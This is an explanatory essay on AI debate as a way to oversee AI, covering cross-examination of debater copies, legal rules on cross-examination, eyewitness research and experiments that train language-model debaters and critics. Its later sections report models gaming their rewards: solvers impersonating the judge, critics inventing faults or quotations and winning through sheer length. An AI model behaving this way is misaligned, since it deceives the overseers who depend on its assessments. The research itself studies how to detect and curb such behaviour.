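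Sometimes the honest debater knows that A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false. If it only gave each a 50% probability, the judge might think there was a 25% chance that both were true. The rules therefore had debaters take their opponent's earlier answers as given, so the honest debater could say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true. Prover-estimator debate later dealt with the same problem by having the challenger give probabilities to combinations of subclaims.

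### The iceberg that changes its meaning

Making the debaters focus on a single claim didn't help if they could change what the claim meant. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the tub overflows.

The displacement of a floating object is the volume of water it pushes aside. Suppose the iceberg has 9 kilograms of ice and a 2-litre air bubble below the waterline. It displaces 9 litres of water, because that much water weighs as much as the iceberg. At first, these are 7 litres of ice and 2 of air. After the air escapes, all 9 are ice. The displacement of the ice alone has risen from 7 litres to 9, but the displacement of the whole iceberg is still 9 litres, so the water level hasn't changed.

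| Meaning of "its displacement" | Did it increase? | If it did, would the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice only | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and air together | No | Yes |

Neither meaning makes both steps of the argument correct. But if the honest debater denies that the displacement increased, the dishonest one can say it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water would rise, the dishonest one can say it meant the whole iceberg. The next round is about only one step, so the judge never sees the two meanings side by side. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy, after a type of castle whose defenders held a comfortable courtyard but retreated to a tower when attacked.

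The honest debater couldn't reliably explain the switch in 250 characters. Judges can't reject every ambiguous argument, because honest debaters write them too. Barnes and colleagues found that "displacement", "due to" and even "weight" all had several reasonable meanings in this one problem, and they expected the ambiguity to be worse in less familiar subjects.

Ambiguity in the original question was easier to deal with. The team added a person called the question-definer, who answered the debaters' questions about what the puzzle meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer. This method can't settle what a debater meant by its own words.

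### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told AXRP that this proved hopeless because nobody can prepare for everything an opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

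The team called this cross-examination. Whenever a debater writes something, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later send this copy a question of up to 200 characters about what it meant, and show the judge the answer. The copy has no information about which part of its argument is now in dispute. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice, before deciding which step to attack.

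- If the copy says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference, because more ice under water doesn't mean that the water rises.
- If it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increased.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.
- If the copy avoids the question, the honest debater asks again in other words, then quotes the evasive replies.

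The dishonest debater wants to give whichever answer suits the current dispute, but the copy doesn't know which answer that is. It can commit to one meaning, which makes one of the two steps false, or vary its answers and risk being caught. Barnes and colleagues thought that a sufficiently evasive debater might still avoid both outcomes. But a debater that refuses to say whether it accepts a claim should be unable to rely on that claim, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

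They also give a numerical example of this. There are four primes up to 10, but the dishonest debater says there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true, but the total counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in the range is 7 and the second claim is false. The copy says that the range starts above 5, so the honest debater attacks the second claim.

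This only works if the honest debater can predict the copy's answers, which AI debaters could do if they are copies of the same model and can see each other's internal activity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that questioning a language model this way is simple, because it only requires running the same model again without the earlier messages of the debate in its context.

The rules let a debater ask copies of its opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copies of a dishonest debater choose between two meanings by coin toss, both meanings will turn up in ten answers 99.8% of the time. But an honest debater who misreads the question one time in 20 will give at least one wrong answer among the ten about 40% of the time. The judge would need to see how often each answer came up to tell a mistake from deception.

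Barnes and colleagues were also concerned about training. A dishonest debater's copies need to agree with each other but be unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates have no secret way to coordinate and lose if they make different moves. The researchers thought such a game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle down.

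People can't make copies of themselves, so the human debaters needed a substitute. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could take the debate back to where the ambiguous statement first appeared, hold the opponent to that answer and continue from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

Another version, which the team hadn't tried when it published the rules, used two-person teams. If a debater seemed to be adapting its answers to the dispute, its partner would answer the same question after reading only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's partner would then try to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess would win the debate. A reader pointed out that a team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge should always issue this challenge, since a blind guess is right half the time. The 2020 update describes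 a simpler version where the partner just answers the opponent's questions.

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes asked for outsiders who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to attack the team's rules by playing against trained honest debaters. Screened judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. She expected honest debaters to win if they understood why their answer was right and had practised. Four months later, she and Christiano reported that the rules had dealt with evasion and ambiguity but not with obfuscated arguments.

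### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time, though the solutions themselves may be exponentially long. The earlier example for NP was checking a completed sudoku. An example for NEXP is a sudoku with more cells than there are atoms in the universe, whose starting numbers follow from a short formula. Nobody could write out or read the completed grid.

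Debate without cross-examination can't solve problems beyond PSPACE, because everything the judge relies on has to fit in the transcript. A computer with about as much memory as the transcript could play through every possible debate, one at a time, and work out which side can force a win. In practice, this limit shows up as ambiguity. If a debater describes something too large for the transcript, such as the full memory of a huge computer, any description will match many states of that memory. After a few rounds, the honest debater can no longer tell which half of the computation contains the mistake.

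With cross-examination, the defender can claim that the giant sudoku has a solution without writing it down. The challenger picks two cells in the same row and asks a separate copy of the defender what is in each one. If both copies say 7, the solution breaks the rules. Neither copy can adjust its answer to avoid this, because it doesn't know which other cell the challenger asked about. If the copies answer consistently, it is as if the defender had filled in the whole grid before the debate began, and the judge needs to look at only two cells.

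*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains that such results give a human judge a strategy that makes the debaters' answers trustworthy if the debaters play as well as possible. The results don't mean that the judge could verify the answer directly, or that real debaters can play that well. The challenger still has to find the clashing cells in an astronomically large grid. A commenter objected that if no machine we can build could play perfectly, an argument about perfect play doesn't show that a real system is safe. Another replied that the result is still worth having, just as people place more trust in learning algorithms that would provably find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power.

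Cross-examination also saves the judge work when the debaters have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare doubly-efficient debate with and without it. Without it, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, and the judge's work grows roughly in proportion to the memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, the judge's work depends mainly on the length of a single question to a human rater. If the computation has to keep track of a 300-page contract but each question concerns one clause, the judge has to read only roughly one clause's worth of text.

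## What courts allow a cross-examiner to ask about

Courts have rules about which statements a witness must defend. These rules deal with much the same problem as a selection rule, because a court can't look into everything a witness has said. In an English or American trial, the side that calls a witness asks its questions first, which Americans call direct examination, and the other side then cross-examines. The rules on what the cross-examiner may ask, and on what happens if they leave something out, go back at least two hundred years.

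### Topics the witness hasn't mentioned

In US federal courts, Rule 611 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits cross-examination to the subject matter of the direct examination and matters affecting the witness's credibility. The trial judge may allow other topics, but counsel must then ask about them "as if on direct examination", usually without suggesting the answers. The Texas Rules of Evidence, by contrast, let counsel ask about any relevant matter. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Regina v Edwards* (1991) that the test is primarily whether a question is relevant to the issue before the court.

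The federal rule was nearly wide too. The Supreme Court's draft allowed questions on any relevant issue, but Congress narrowed it before it became law in 1975. According to the official notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, the House committee thought the narrow rule would help each side present its case in an orderly way, and pointed out that 39 states already had it. The notes also quote the evidence scholar Charles McCormick, who found the other arguments evenly balanced but favoured the wide rule because it saves time. Under the narrow rule, lawyers argue about what the direct examination covered, first at trial and then on appeal. The textbook chapter *Scope of Cross-Examination* reports that federal courts generally interpret the limit generously, allowing questions about "all inferences and implications" of the testimony.

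The wide rule lets a cross-examiner ask about any claim relevant to the outcome. The narrow rule also requires the witness, or the lawyer who called them, to have raised the subject.

The pull-request debate shows why the wide rule suits AI debaters better. The library version in the production system settled that debate, and the defender had never mentioned it. Under the narrow rule, the debaters might first have had to argue about whether the version was part of the subject. A defender that writes its own argument could also keep an awkward topic out of the debate by not mentioning it. At a trial, opposing counsel can often call the same witness later and ask about the topic then. A debate would need a similar later stage to make the narrow rule safe.

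### A chance to answer

In August 1891, a solicitor called Cecil Dunn drew up a document in which residents of Hampstead, in London, authorised him to take their neighbour James Browne before the magistrates for annoying them. Browne sued Dunn for libel, arguing that the document was a sham and that nobody had really wanted to hire Dunn.

Six of the people who had signed it testified that they had. Browne's lawyers asked some of them no questions and asked the others only about their quarrels with Browne, then invited the jury to disbelieve all six. The jury awarded Browne £20. The Court of Appeal overturned the verdict, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the Court of Appeal's decision in *Browne v Dunn* (1893).

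Lord Herschell, the Lord Chancellor, said a lawyer who intends to suggest that a witness is lying must raise this with the witness during cross-examination, while the witness can still explain. He thought too much questioning could be fairer than asking nothing and making the accusation afterwards. He made an exception for witnesses who plainly knew what the other side would say.

The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in *Griffiths v TUI (UK) Ltd* (2023). Peter Griffiths had fallen ill on a package holiday in Turkey, and a microbiologist concluded that food or drink at the hotel was the likely cause. The holiday company, TUI, didn't cross-examine the microbiologist or call its own expert. It waited until the eve of the trial to criticise gaps in his reasoning, and the trial judge accepted the criticisms. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was unfair, because the microbiologist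 might have filled the gaps if anyone had asked him to.

The UK Supreme Court said the rule protects the witness, the side that called the witness, and the judge, who can assess a criticism better after hearing the witness's answer. The court accepted that counsel can't raise every possible doubt in a complex case. The rule may not apply if the point is insignificant, if the evidence is plainly incredible, or if an expert has already had a proper chance to respond in writing.

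The United States tightened a related rule in December 2024. Rule 613 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now ordinarily requires counsel to let a witness explain or deny an earlier inconsistent statement before anyone else gives evidence of it. The old version allowed the explanation to come afterwards, which could mean calling the witness back. A witness who is asked first may admit the contradiction, and then nobody needs to prove it. The North Dakota courts followed the federal change in March 2026.

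The principle of notice lets a challenger rely on an objection only if the defender has had a chance to answer it. Suppose the defender cites 66 studies, and the challenger spends the debate on one of them, then claims in its last message that 17 others used invented data. Under *Browne v Dunn*, the judge should ignore the accusation or give the defender another turn. This would remove the advantage that AI critics gained in training by saving their best criticism for the end.

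Counsel doesn't have to reveal the purpose of each question in advance. In *Goldsmith v Sandilands* (2002), Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia said that it is sometimes unfair to make lawyers disclose where their questions are heading. A challenger can therefore follow the notice rule and still question copies of a debater that don't know which claim is in dispute. The challenger can first establish what the defender meant, then confront it with the contradiction.

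The rule is less helpful when the challenger can't find the flaw. The Supreme Court described the microbiologist's report as terse and said it left many relevant questions unanswered, but Griffiths still won, largely because TUI hadn't challenged the report properly. The court could reasonably hold that silence against TUI, which had obtained a report from another microbiologist and chosen not to use it. But a challenger facing an obfuscated argument is silent only because it can't find the flaw, so its silence shouldn't count as acceptance.

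### Side issues

Counsel may ask a witness about many things that bear only on the witness's honesty, but if the question concerns a side issue, called a collateral matter, they may not bring other evidence to show that the answer was false. Under the classic test, which the English judge Chief Baron Pollock gave in 1847, counsel may contradict an answer if the rules would have allowed them to prove the fact as part of their own case.

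*The Collateral Facts Bar* (Stewart, 2026) uses a Canadian fraud trial to show why courts have this rule. The accused, Melnichuk, faced a charge concerning a mortgage document. The prosecutor asked whether he had ever claimed to be a chartered accountant, and he said no. The prosecutor produced an unrelated document that described him as one, and called his ex-wife to say she had found it in his office. The defence then called two people from the company that had prepared that document. They said they had assumed he was a chartered accountant, but that he had corrected them and refused to sign it.

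The trial judge disbelieved Melnichuk, partly because of this document, and convicted him. He won a new trial on appeal because the prosecution should not have been allowed to contradict his answer.

Each witness took up a claim made by the one before, as happens when a debate recurses. But in an argument tree, settling a claim at the bottom helps to settle the claims above it, whereas here the court could have established exactly who wrote the document without learning anything more about the mortgage.

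Courts do allow a witness to be contradicted on a fact that affects their account of the main events. Stewart gives the example of a woman who testified for her brother at his trial and denied telling a police officer that she would never testify against him. The prosecution was entitled to prove that she had said it, because it suggested a reason for her to slant her evidence. Stewart also accepts contradicting a witness on what McCormick called a "linchpin", a detail that a witness who had really been present could not have got wrong.

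Suppose the defender in the drug debate gives the wrong publication year for one study. The challenger can mention the mistake, but a round spent on it would be wasted. A mistake would be worth pursuing if the defender claimed to have read the study closely and described its patients as elderly when the study was on mice, because that casts doubt on everything the defender has said about the study.

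Some judges and scholars would drop the categories and ask in each case whether the contradiction is worth the court's time. Stewart replies that this invites the long detours the rule exists to prevent. In 2005, six judges of the High Court of Australia also declined to reduce the rule to a guide for managing cases. A fixed test has a further advantage in AI debates because debaters can learn in training what it excludes. The argument games that determine relevance from the pattern of attacks between arguments offer one such test, but they don't cover evidence about a speaker's reliability.

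A debate should give more room to evidence that the defender lied about something else when the judge has to take more on trust. A jury often has only the witness's word for what happened. In a debate, such a lie matters little if the judge can check the last claim directly. It matters more if the judge has to rely on the defender's summary of a document that is too long to read.

### Putting words in the witness's mouth

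A leading question suggests its own answer, as in "The car was red, wasn't it?" Rule 611 discourages such questions on direct examination, because a friendly witness may adopt the lawyer's version. It ordinarily allows them on cross-examination, where the witness has less reason to go along. The distinction depends on whose side the witness is on, so a lawyer may ask leading questions of a hostile witness they called, and the judge may forbid them when a lawyer cross-examines a friendly witness.

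Leading questions let the challenger choose the exact wording of the claim the defender must accept or reject. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask, "By 'displacement' you mean the ice alone, don't you?" This is harder to evade than an open question about what the word means. A defender that is trying to win also has good reason to reject a false suggestion.

*Goldsmith v Sandilands* shows that witnesses sometimes accept a false suggestion from a cross-examiner. Goldsmith, a police officer in Western Australia, said he had hurt his back in a police car that a colleague was driving. The colleague said Goldsmith had hurt it playing indoor cricket a few days earlier. The colleague's lawyer suggested to Goldsmith that the cricket centre was in President Street. Goldsmith agreed, saying the name rang a bell, but the centre was in another suburb, about three kilometres away.

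The address hardly mattered, since Goldsmith had already conceded that he might have played there on the night in question. Gleeson noted that a telephone directory could presumably have settled it. But the colleague later gave a hesitant description of the street, and Goldsmith's lawyers wanted to reopen their case to show that it was wrong. The trial judge refused, and the High Court eventually dismissed Goldsmith's appeal. A leading question had introduced the error, and the rule on collateral matters kept it from taking up more of the trial.

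### A witness is not a debater

Courts can give lawyers this much freedom partly because a witness has a different job from an AI debater. A witness is supposed to report what they know, under oath, and can go to prison for lying. Many witnesses have no stake in the result, although some start to take sides when a lawyer attacks them. An AI defender is rewarded for winning, so it will look for answers that concede as little as possible, and a judge should not take its confidence as a sign of sincerity.

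A cross-examiner also has information that a challenger facing an obfuscated argument lacks. Counsel comes to court with documents, earlier statements and the client's account, and often knows the true answer before asking the question. Gleeson noted that lawyers usually know more about their cases than the judge does.

For these reasons, the legal rules are most useful for deciding when a challenge is fair and relevant. They leave the choice among those challenges to counsel, who is in a good position to make it. Browne's lawyers knew which testimony they wanted the jury to reject, which is why the Hampstead case could be decided on questions that nobody asked.

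### Wigmore's engine

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The US Supreme Court repeated the phrase in *California v. Green* (1970), and the Court has also relied on cross-examination to expose weaknesses in eyewitness identifications. Some lawyers' experience supports Wigmore's view. In the speech *Cross examination of difficult witnesses*, the Australian federal judge Owens (2026) says that the most difficult witness to cross-examine must be one who is honest and reliable, has a good memory and stays calm.

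Experiments can test Wigmore's claim more directly, because the researchers know what the witness saw. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed adults a video of a mock crime. Half of them then picked up false details by discussing the video with another participant. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone.

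After the cross-examination, the misled witnesses and the others were equally accurate. But witnesses in both groups had changed many of their answers, including correct ones, and Valentine and Maras concluded that cross-examination had harmed the accuracy of their testimony.

Children can be even easier to persuade to change their answers. In an experiment by Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, five- and six-year-olds took part in a staged event and answered questions about it. An interviewer later questioned them again in the style of a defence lawyer, trying to get them to change their answers. Most changed at least one, including correct answers as well as incorrect ones. Nine- and ten-year-olds resisted better in a later experiment, but cross-examination made their accounts less accurate too.

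Courts have introduced closed-circuit television, screens, support people and simpler oaths to make testifying easier for children, according to the review *Disorder in the Courtroom*. The review found that direct examination had also become more suitable for children in some places, but the process of cross-examination had not changed.

Wade and Spearing (2022), in *The effect of cross-examination style questions on adult eyewitness accuracy*, found that the effect of such questions on accuracy depends on the type of question and on how confident the witness is. This is a problem for a judge who treats a firm answer as a true one, because a witness may be confidently wrong, or right but easily talked out of it.

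These experiments all measured what happened to the witness's answers. A jury might still learn something from watching a witness struggle, so *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2023) studied the people who judge the testimony. Telling eyewitnesses that they identified the right person makes it harder for others to distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. In the study, 128 people watched either the direct examination alone or both the direct examination and the cross-examination. As the title indicates, adding the cross-examination did not solve the problem.

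The people in these experiments were mostly trying to tell the truth, so the results show how cross-examination affects honest mistakes, but not how it affects lies. Wigmore could still be right about liars, who have to invent new answers that fit their old ones. A dishonest AI debater is more like a liar than a confused eyewitness. But an honest debater may resemble the eyewitness if it has learned to give way when someone sounds certain. In that case, the questions that expose a dishonest debater will also defeat an honest one.

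### When pressure tells the judge something

Cross-examination can make testimony less accurate even if it changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a witness answers 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. If she then changes two of her four wrong answers and four of her right ones under cross-examination, she ends with 14 correct.

| | Originally right | Originally wrong | Total |
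|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before cross-examination | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Answers she keeps | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Answers she changes | 4 | 2 | 6 |

She was twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but she now has only 14 right answers, the 12 she kept and the two she corrected. In general, if a share *a* of the answers is right to begin with, cross-examination improves them only if

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*,

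where *w* is the chance that she changes a wrong answer and *r* the chance that she changes a right one. With 80% right at the start, she would have to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer. With 95% right, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

The judge can still learn something from her changes. Of the 14 answers she kept, 12 (86%) are right, compared with 80% of all her original answers. Of the six she changed, four (67%) were originally right. The judge should therefore have more confidence in the answers she kept and less in the original versions of the six she changed, but shouldn't simply adopt the new versions. Likewise, an AI debate shouldn't be set up to count every concession as a correction.

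How much the judge learns from a challenge depends on how much more often true claims survive it than false ones. If three quarters of true claims and half of false ones survive, survival is mild evidence that a claim is true. If both survive equally often, the judge learns nothing from the challenge, however many false claims it defeats. If true claims survive less often, perhaps because they take longer to explain, the judge would do better without the challenge.

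The same test applies to a selection rule. In the 64-step chain, passing one random check is almost no evidence that a result is correct, because a wrong result nearly always passes too. The check is far more informative when a challenger who knows where the error is picks the step, unless the challenger can make a correct result fail just as easily by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

To find out whether a form of questioning works, researchers therefore have to measure both how often it exposes claims they know to be false and how often it discredits claims they know to be true.

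## What experiments with language models show

Researchers can give a language model thousands of arguments, plant errors in some, and count how often it misses an error and how often it objects to a sound step. Each selection rule depends on abilities these tests can measure. A challenger that picks the target has to find the error, and the judge has to recognise it once someone points to it. A defender that bets against stated probabilities needs an opponent whose probabilities are somewhat informative.

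### Finding the first wrong step

The usual test gives a model a problem and a numbered solution. The model must identify the earliest wrong step, or answer −1 if every step is right. *LSR-Ben* (2026) uses this test for logic, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. It counts only the earliest error because it is hard to say whether a later step that relies on a wrong result is itself wrong.

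*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) scores models on two measures. Correct accuracy is the share of sound solutions that a model passes. Error accuracy is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A model that passes 90% of sound solutions and locates half of the errors scores 64%. A model that passes every solution or rejects every solution scores zero.

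The title refers to the difference between the step that causes a failure and the step where it becomes visible. Suppose a challenger notices an absurd number at step 50 of the 64-step chain. If it attacks step 50, it loses, because that step follows correctly from step 49 and the mistake is at step 39.

Being good at solving problems doesn't make a model good at finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) cites Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that solved 96.8% of the problems in a well-known set of school mathematics questions. But even the best models of that period struggled to find the first error in a student's solution. They did markedly better when given a corrected version that kept the student's approach, so that the steps lined up.

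An honest server in the halving method has the same advantage, but a challenger that reached the right answer by a quicker route does not.

Researchers also vary how much of the solution a model sees. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) has the model read from the beginning and stop at the first wrong or unjustified step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a model reviews physics solutions one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and gives the probability that the current step contains a genuine error. A challenger in prover-estimator debate has to produce similar numbers.

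Errors are common in AI solutions to hard problems. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to difficult mathematics problems and marked 780 of them, or 42%, as wrong. The errors tended to come in the middle of a solution, after a few correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

A judge who checked one of these 1,860 steps at random would have a 42% chance of finding an error, compared with a one in 64 chance in the chain. But these solutions weren't written to hide errors, and a defender that expected random checks would have good reason to make one error instead of many.

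The most recent results are much better. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models had found around 30% of the errors about 18 months before. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

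When a challenger reports no errors in a paper, that is therefore much better evidence that the paper is right than it used to be. Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident in the paper and the challenger never raises false alarms. If the challenger reports no errors, the judge's confidence rises to 59% if the challenger finds 30% of errors, 86% if it finds five in six, and 99% if it finds 99%.

The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, when they measured how often the reported errors were real. Their test covers a fixed list of error types. Errors in an obfuscated argument are harder to find because its author built it so that a search would fail. Ordinary criticism may be harder too. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that eight AI reviewers together missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that people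 had found in conference papers.

### Checking whether the criticism is sound

A model rewarded for criticising an argument may learn to invent faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a model to mark mathematical proofs.

In one experiment, a verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, its reward depended on how close this score was to a human expert's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score, even if the faults it listed weren't there.

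Shao and colleagues then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the faults listed in a report exist and justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a report with invented faults received a smaller reward. The reports' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself gave these ratings, so new ratings from experts would have been stronger evidence.

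Shao and colleagues found that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check. Debate relies on the same difference when the challenger points out an error the judge couldn't have found and the judge rules on it.

The researchers used this to label new proofs without human help. The verifier wrote several reports on each proof. If a report found fault with the proof, the meta-verifier checked that report several times, and it counted only if most of these checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

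They also trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's scores as part of its reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the assessment count for 24% of the reward, so that the model earned more reward by admitting a mistake than by denying it.

For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, then improved the best proofs. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

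Repeated reading can find a fault that a single reading would probably miss. If each of 64 independent readings has a 5% chance of finding it, at least one will do so 96% of the time. But if each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof will fail at least one of the 64 checks 47% of the time, so the verifier must be kept from reporting faults that aren't there. In practice the readings aren't fully independent, since a model may overlook the same step every time.

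### Giving the judge a critic

In most of the early experiments, debaters argued about a story that they could quote from but the judge hadn't read. With human debaters, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. With AI debaters, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks in which the debaters had no more information than the judge, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the findings on those tasks as more mixed.

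People may be harder to help when they already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They gave a first answer, discussed the claim with one or two AI advisers for three rounds, and answered again. As judges, they could question the advisers, so they had some control over which points to press.

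Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

| Judges with mainstream views | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the discussion | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Right at first, then wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |
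| Wrong at first, then right | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Right after the discussion | 71.1% | 55.9% |

Debate and a single adviser corrected judges' wrong answers about equally often. Debate did better only because the single adviser talked more judges out of right answers. When the adviser argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the true one, about half of all judges in the study changed their minds. An opponent therefore helped by protecting correct beliefs, whereas cross-examination undermined the correct beliefs of eyewitnesses.

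Elasky and colleagues suggest that when the judge is an AI model, debate helps if the critic, on its own, can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can. When they changed the judge's size and instructions, scores with a critic stayed within 0.014 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores with a single adviser varied with the judge's own ability. The judge may therefore have been relying mostly on the critic's opinion.

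The judge also needs some ability of its own. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same research, reports that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level. Another version adds that rebuttals brought no benefit, since the judge did just as well after reading the solution and one speech by the critic. In this setting, the improvement came from a second opinion rather than from narrowing a disagreement to a smaller claim.

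### Training against a critic

These experiments mostly used models that had not been trained to debate. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report a significant improvement from training, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model to find out whether the answers themselves would improve. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker model, which stayed the same throughout training, judged whether the final answer was correct. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

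| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas without one it fell as training went on, even as the rewards kept rising. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of the solver's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

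Without a word limit, the critic learned to win nearly every debate through length, and accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it was still rewarded for getting the solver's answer rejected.

With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised this judge's accuracy close to that of the standard judge, but didn't help the standard judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' result for judges that were already good enough, and suggests that rebuttals matter most when the judge can't spot a false accusation alone.

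Brown-Cohen and Kenton also report that a critic can learn to recognise wrong solutions without learning to convince the judge that they are wrong. The critic learned well when they rewarded it for giving the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

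Part of the difficulty is that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can contain a false step and still end in the right answer. If the critic exposes such a step, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to check the answer. The experiment therefore tests a critic who can attack anything, without the recursion that is supposed to spare the judge this work.

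Splitting a solution into steps doesn't always help. When the team told a solver without a critic to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They guess that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They think the results differed because the model Wells's team used could already solve most of its easier problems, which led the team to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

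Results are also mixed on whether the critic needs training. In Google DeepMind's early trials, using a fixed critic was no better than using none. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe work by Gould and colleagues in which critics improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well as the solver added little. Gould and colleagues approximated training by generating many answers and keeping the best, so their critic could not learn to behave very differently from how it did originally.

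After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so they can tolerate a critic that lies as long as the solver's answers get better. Someone who wants to use the debate itself to check an answer can't be as tolerant of a lying critic.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In prover-estimator debate, the challenger gives every subclaim a probability and the defender picks which one to examine. Guan and Hou published the first attempt to train language models in this protocol. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and the top claim was always that a particular answer was correct.

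Training repeated the following steps up to 100 times.

1. The debaters held three debates on each question in a batch. Each debate continued until it reached a simple claim or a depth limit.
2. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the subclaims were true. They checked the last claims several times and took a majority vote.
3. The challenger learned from these verdicts. Its penalty for each subclaim was (*y* − *p*)², where *p* was its probability and *y* was 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Averaged over many claims, this penalty is called the Brier score.
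4. After every fifth round, the defender learned too. Its reward was higher if it found subclaims where the challenger's probability was wrong and if the debate led to a correct answer.

The challenger learned more often than the defender, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend.

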